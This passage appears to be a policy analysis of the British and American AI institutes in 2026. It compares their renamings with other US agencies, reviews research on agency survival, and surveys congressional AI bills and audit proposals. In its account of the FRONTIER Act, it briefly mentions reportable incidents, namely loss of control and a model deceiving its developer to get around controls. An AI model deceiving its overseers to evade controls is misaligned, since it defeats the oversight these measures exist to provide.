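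NHTSA has still had bitter fights. It pushed carmakers toward a device that stopped a car from starting until the people in front had buckled their seat belts. Drivers hated the device so much that in 1974 Congress prohibited the agency from requiring it. In 1981 the Reagan administration withdrew a rule that would have required airbags or automatic belts. Insurers sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that NHTSA had not adequately justified the withdrawal. Both fights were about a particular device, its cost and how many lives it would save. The carmakers' side did not need to attack "safety" itself, which would have made them look foolish.

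An AI safety institute has neither of these advantages. No law defines which AI harms count for the British or American body, and several of the harms they test for have never happened, so those can't be counted. NHTSA is also a regulator, whose decisions can be challenged in court. A clear definition can keep opponents from changing what an agency's name means, but it doesn't protect the agency from job cuts. NHTSA lost staff in the federal cuts of 2025, including people who worked on automated vehicles.

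### When did a new name help?

The table compares the seven cases.

| Case | Disputed word | Main critics | Name | Mandate | Money and staff | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHCPR | "Policy" | Spine surgeons, House Republicans | Became AHRQ in 1999 | Lost guidelines, gained quality and medical errors | Cut by about a fifth in 1996, more than doubled by 2002, lost most staff from 2025 | Nearly everything except guidelines, until 2025 |
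| National Biological Survey | "Survey" | Landowners, House Republicans | "Service" in 1995, absorbed by USGS in 1996 | New limits on private land and volunteers | Cut by about 15 percent in 1996 | Most research centers |
| CDC gun research | "Gun control", in a rider | National Rifle Association, Republicans | No change | Ban on advocacy | $2.6 million redirected, $12.5 million a year by 2026 | Little at CDC for two decades, some at the Justice Department |
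| Public Health England | "Public health" | Ministers, newspapers | UK Health Security Agency in 2021 | Split in two | Not comparable, because of pandemic testing | Laboratories and infection work, with inequalities moved to the ministry |
| NOAA Climate Service | "Climate" | House Republicans | Blocked in 2011 | No change | No new money requested | The existing data and forecasts |
| National Renewable Energy Laboratory | "Renewable" | Trump administration | National Laboratory of the Rockies in 2025 | Broadened to other energy | Layoffs before the renaming | Too early to tell |
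| NHTSA | None | Carmakers and drivers, over particular rules | No change | Defined by law | Staff cuts in 2025 | Standards, recalls and crash records |

AHRQ is the only case here where a new name plausibly protected an agency's work. The name came after the agency had dropped its guidelines and insurers had come to support it, when Congress wrote a law confirming the change. The new name probably made it easier for politicians who had wanted to abolish AHCPR to vote for AHRQ, since they could tell themselves and others that it was a different sort of agency. That benefit depended on the agency having actually changed.

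The National Biological Survey changed its name but kept the work its critics objected to, and its legal position remained as weak as before. Congress abolished it fifteen months later. The new name didn't save the agency, but it almost certainly didn't cause the cuts either, because Republicans had already targeted the agency. The American AI center's renaming in 2025 looks more like AHCPR's, since the center's mandate changed along with its name.

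CDC's injury center lost most of its gun research for about twenty years while its name stayed the same. Nearly the reverse happened at NOAA, where a heated dispute over a name did not change the agency's daily work. In both cases, the agency's spending and publications would have been a much better guide to its work than its name.

Someone judging AHRQ's 1999 renaming in 2002 would have called it a great success, but someone looking only at 2026 might call it a failure. The later judgment would be unfair, because a new name can't be expected to keep working for 25 years against an administration that is cutting research in general. Still, because judgments of a renaming can change so much over time, any verdict on the AI institutes so soon after theirs is provisional.

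These cases also can't show how often names matter, because they were selected for having caused disputes, and people tend to forget name changes that didn't. NIST, which houses the American AI center, was the National Bureau of Standards until 1988, and GAO was the General Accounting Office until 2004. Neither change caused much dispute, and there must be many more like them. If most renamings are uneventful, a list of disputed ones greatly exaggerates how much names matter. The list could also understate their importance, since some agencies may have avoided a dispute by choosing a bland name at the start.

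Politicians are also more likely to rename an agency that is already in trouble. If renamed agencies then do badly, the earlier trouble may be the cause, rather than the new name. To separate the two, a researcher would have to list every scientific agency that governments renamed over several decades, find similar agencies that faced similar hostility but kept their names, and compare their budgets and publications for years afterwards. The closest this section comes to such a comparison is the Bureau of Mines, which had an undisputed name but was the one agency discussed here that Congress closed.

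## What else decides whether such an agency lasts?

Political scientists have argued since the 1970s about why some government agencies last and others disappear. Their best-known explanations concern law, party politics and reputation, and none depends on the agency's name.

### How often do governments close agencies?

Herbert Kaufman started the debate in 1976 with his book *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* He listed 175 organizations that existed inside the main US executive departments in 1923 and checked which still existed in 1973. Only 27, or about 15 percent, had gone. Kaufman concluded that agencies could die but rarely did.

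Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, argued that this method made agencies seem longer-lasting than they were. For example, an agency created by Congress in 1930 and closed in 1950 would have existed in neither of Kaufman's years, so he would not have counted it. Lewis instead followed 426 agencies that the federal government created between 1946 and 1997, using an official directory with an appendix of abolished agencies. By the end of 1997, 251 no longer existed. Lewis gives this as 62 percent, but 251 of 426 is 59 percent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

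To find out what raised the risk, Lewis used a Cox proportional hazards model, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. It has the form

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

where h(t) is the risk that an agency closes at age t, given that it has lasted that long, and h₀(t) is the baseline risk at that age. Each x is a fact about the agency or its circumstances, usually 1 for yes and 0 for no, and each β measures how much that fact matters.

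Agencies that Congress had created by law had about half the risk of agencies that the executive branch had created alone (β = −0.73, and exp(−0.73) ≈ 0.48). The risk was about 67 percent higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. It was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress. An agency's budget had no clear effect.

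These figures suggest how exposed the American institute was in 2025. It had no founding law, unified government had just replaced divided government, and the new president was an opponent of the one whose administration had created it. Multiplying Lewis's estimates for those two political changes gives 1.68 × 1.95, or about 3.3 times the earlier risk. A founding law would have cut that to about 1.6 times.

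Lewis's data are only a rough guide, because they end in 1997 and exclude research bodies and offices too small for the directory, so they might well have excluded the AI center. Congress may also be more likely to write laws for agencies that already have supporters, in which case some of the protection comes from those supporters rather than the law.

An agency's risk of termination also depends on its age. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that the risk rises at first and peaks about five years after an agency starts work. The British and American institutes will both reach that age in November 2028, the month of the next US presidential election. Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies are less likely to be terminated under divided government, which the United States will have from January 2027, when Democrats take over Congress.

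Daniel Carpenter is better known for another explanation, that agencies protect themselves by earning a good reputation. According to Legal Planet's *Is Bureaucratic Leadership an Oxymoron?* (2012), he traced the parcel post and the early federal food and drug law to mid-level officials, who often succeeded despite an indifferent or hostile Congress. They had built networks of farmers, academics and businesses that trusted their agencies' work. *Reputation and Public Administration* (Carpenter and Krause, 2012) defines reputation as "a set of beliefs about an organization's capacities, intentions, history, and mission" held by several audiences at once.

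The American center has a strong reputation among specialists. Transformer reported that it is widely credited with some of the best technical talent in Washington. But the White House and the public don't necessarily share that respect, and an agency that can't publish its findings has few ways to win over either. The halt to the center's reports in June 2026 therefore probably weakened it politically as well as depriving readers of information.

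### The two institutes compared

The table shows where the British institute and the American center stood in late 2026.

| Factor | British institute | American center |
|---|---|---|
| Founding law | None | None |
| Yearly budget | £60 million, before the £120 million announced in October | Up to $10 million, plus half of a $10 million loan |
| Leadership | Two directors | An acting director |
| Host | Science department until its abolition in July | NIST, with informal reporting to the White House |
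| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Main allies | Prime minister, a Commons committee, other agencies | Members of Congress from both parties, OpenAI |

The lack of a founding law can't explain why the two bodies fared differently, because neither had one. Such a law would also offer less protection in Britain, where the government normally controls the House of Commons and could repeal it much more easily than an American president could. Even with a founding law, the health research agency AHRQ lost most of its staff after January 2025.

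The American center's allocation is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News published in November 2026. Other sources roughly support both figures. Congress appropriated "up to $10 million" for fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), so the amount is a ceiling and NIST may have spent less. One-eighth implies a British budget of about $80 million, which matches the official £60 million for 2026–27 at $1.33 to the pound.

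Other ways of counting give different ratios. Transformer included the loan from a federal technology fund and put the British budget at almost six times the American one, and the British staff at more than three times the American staff. With the new £120 million, the British budget could average £90 million a year, about twelve times the American appropriation.

Lewis's results suggest that a small budget alone wouldn't get the center closed. But a small budget does limit what the center can do, and would limit it more if Congress made testing compulsory. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a testing requirement would be effective only once the center had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

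Neither government has protected its institute's leaders from removal, so the important difference was how politicians used their power over appointments. Transformer reported that the White House intervened to remove Collin Burns after four days. The British institute also had some turnover, including an interim director appointed in September 2025 who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, but no British official publicly forced out a director.

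The host department also seems to matter less than one might expect. The British institute lost its parent department in July 2026 and was advising the prime minister directly by November. The American center stayed inside NIST throughout and had a much worse year. Members of Congress have discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, State or War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), according to Transformer. Energy has national security facilities and already works with AI companies on supercomputing, so moving the center there has some technical merit. But an energy secretary would answer to the same president, so the department would have been no better placed to resist the White House in June.

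Both bodies depend on companies for access to unreleased models. The British institute is also vulnerable to US government decisions about that access, because most of the leading developers are American. When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models in June 2026, the order presumably applied to British officials too.

Companies can also be allies. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI asked policymakers to give the American center more money and support. That helps in a budget fight, but if an agency's most influential supporters are the companies it tests, it has a reason not to annoy them. The officials Carpenter studied were safer because the groups that trusted them wanted different things.

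### Attempts to write the American center into law

The center's supporters in Congress have tried repeatedly to establish it in law. The 2024 bills died, including Jay Obernolte's "reliability" bill in the House, but Obernolte announced in February 2025 that he would try again. Baksh (2025), in *Rep. Obernolte plans to reintroduce bill codifying AI Safety Institute at NIST*, quotes him using the institute's original name, apparently without discomfort.

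He returned to the subject in June 2026 with two proposals. On June 2, he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of a long AI policy bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The draft kept the name "Center for AI Standards and Innovation" and would have authorized $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop. It would also have had the center license private auditors and required large developers to hire one, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

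The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* described industry objections to the audits and a penalty of $1 million per violation. According to Transformer, the draft lost most Democrats' support because they thought its ban on state AI laws was too broad.

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which Obernolte introduced on June 18, was much more modest. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously a week later. The center's name was still unsettled in the bill's June 16 draft. The draft would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation", but its table of contents still said "Standards", and one heading still used "advancement and reliability" from 2024.

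The U.S. bill names cyberattacks, CBRN threats and threats to economic security among the risks to measure, but doesn't mention loss of control or discrimination. It would give the center no power to regulate, and the law would expire after five years.

Three of the bill's provisions address what went wrong in 2026. The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process it convened on AI policy. The director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council and decide whether to publish the center's evaluations. But the bill sets no term of office and no limits on removal, so an administration could still replace a director who published something unwelcome. Developers could also block the center from publishing information they had supplied, which would write its dependence on them into law.

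The bill would authorize $20 million a year, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. Transformer reported that House rules prevented the committee from going above $20 million. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's limit of 15 specially paid technical experts.

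Saxena reported in September that none of the AI bills the committee cleared that summer had reached the House floor (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In an August letter, senators had argued that evaluating frontier models properly "requires a statutory framework" (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

By early December Congress had three more ambitious proposals, all of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. The table adds the two proposals from June.

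| Proposal | Responsible body | Risks stressed | Who tests models | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Serious safety incidents | The center and licensed private auditors | Draft, June |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Center for AI Security and Innovation | Cyber, CBRN, economic security | The center, with companies' consent | Approved by committee, June |
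| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security (July version) | Catastrophic risk, including loss of control | Licensed private verifiers | Introduced in July, since revised |
| SAFE AI Act | A Commerce Department regulator | Public safety, infrastructure, national security, rapid automated AI research | Government evaluators inside companies | Draft, December |
| MONITOR Act | A Commerce Department regulator | Dangers of the most advanced models | Private verifiers | Announced December 3 |

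The FRONTIER Act grew out of the discussion draft. Obernolte sponsored the July 23 version, which covered transparency, audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Reportable incidents include theft of a model's weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. It is the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

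Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act goes further in some respects. According to Hashim and colleagues, the center could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require "meaningful human oversight" of their development. In effect, the center could ban fully automated AI research. Most of the bill's measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months, which is a long time given how quickly AI is improving.

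The word "safety" is prominent again in these proposals. SAFE stands for Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations, and its three sponsors announced it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Schiff also called his bill part of a "Major AI Safety Package" in the release carried by Targeted News Service. One of SAFE's sponsors, Celeste Maloy, is a Utah Republican. A single sponsor is weak evidence about the party, but she evidently didn't think the word made the bill impossible to support.

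A law along these lines would probably make the center harder to close but give it more opponents. In 2024, the institute could not fine anyone or delay a product. A center that could do both would have opponents with billions of dollars at stake, and a future Congress could pass another law to weaken it.

### Evaluators outside government

A change of administration might affect private evaluators less than a government agency. According to Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes private evaluation, wants a "competitive market of independent verifiers" because AI changes faster than lawmakers can write rules. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors.

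A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one. To prevent this, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opted in, and assign each one an auditor. Auditors would then have less to gain from pleasing a particular client.

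The proposal also gives a legal reason not to rely on a government tester alone. It argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have eroded federal agencies' independence and expertise. One of these, *Slaughter*, concerned the president's power to remove a member of an independent commission. Even if Congress gave the AI center's director a fixed term, the president might therefore be able to remove the director before it ended.

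The clearinghouse would still be a federal body, so an administration could pressure it by appointing its leaders or withdrawing an auditor's accreditation. Participation would also be voluntary, and the companies that most need scrutiny may be the least likely to opt in.

The Institute for Security and Technology raises a more practical objection to building a private system from scratch. It suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent. That seems right for weapons-related tests, which require classified knowledge. Private auditors make more sense for checking whether a company follows its own safety procedures, because that work requires many hours inside the company but little classified knowledge.

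### Why did the two bodies fare differently?

The British and American institutes both dropped "safety" from their names and narrowed their work towards security within four months of each other. By the end of 2026, the British institute had more money, published regularly and had a prime minister who listened to it, while the American institute had lost two directors and much of its freedom to publish. Changing the name and narrowing the mandate were therefore not enough to make an institute stable.

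The new names may still have had an effect. The American center might have fared even worse as a "safety institute" under an administration that associated the word with censorship. A focus on security could also have helped in Britain and hurt in the United States, because more powerful agencies competed for the work only in Washington. The two governments also chose different names, and only Britain's included "security".

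Comparing just two countries also can't separate the effect of the name from the effects of everything else that differs between them. Comparing the American center with itself over time is more informative. Its name, mandate, host and legal status were the same in June 2026 as in January, and its budget was about the same. In January it was publishing evaluations and had praise from the Republican-led House Science Committee. By June it had lost one director and officials had stopped its reports. The factors that stayed constant can't explain the timing of that change, but the arrival of Mythos can, because it gave senior officials a reason to care who tested AI.

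This argument applies to the other constant factors too. The center's small budget and lack of a founding law left it with little protection in 2026, but they didn't cause the trouble. The British institute was legally just as weak, and ministers could have used its own testing incident that summer as a reason to restrict it, but they gave it more money.

Party politics explains some of this contrast, though not quite as Lewis's model would suggest. Lewis used a change of governing party as a proxy for hostility to an agency. Britain also changed its governing party, in July 2024, but Labour was not hostile to the institute it inherited.

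The difference between the countries' AI industries may be another reason. Most of the companies that the American center tests are American, and President Trump regards them as essential to national power. A critical report on one of their models causes political trouble in Washington, while a critical report in London usually concerns a foreign company.
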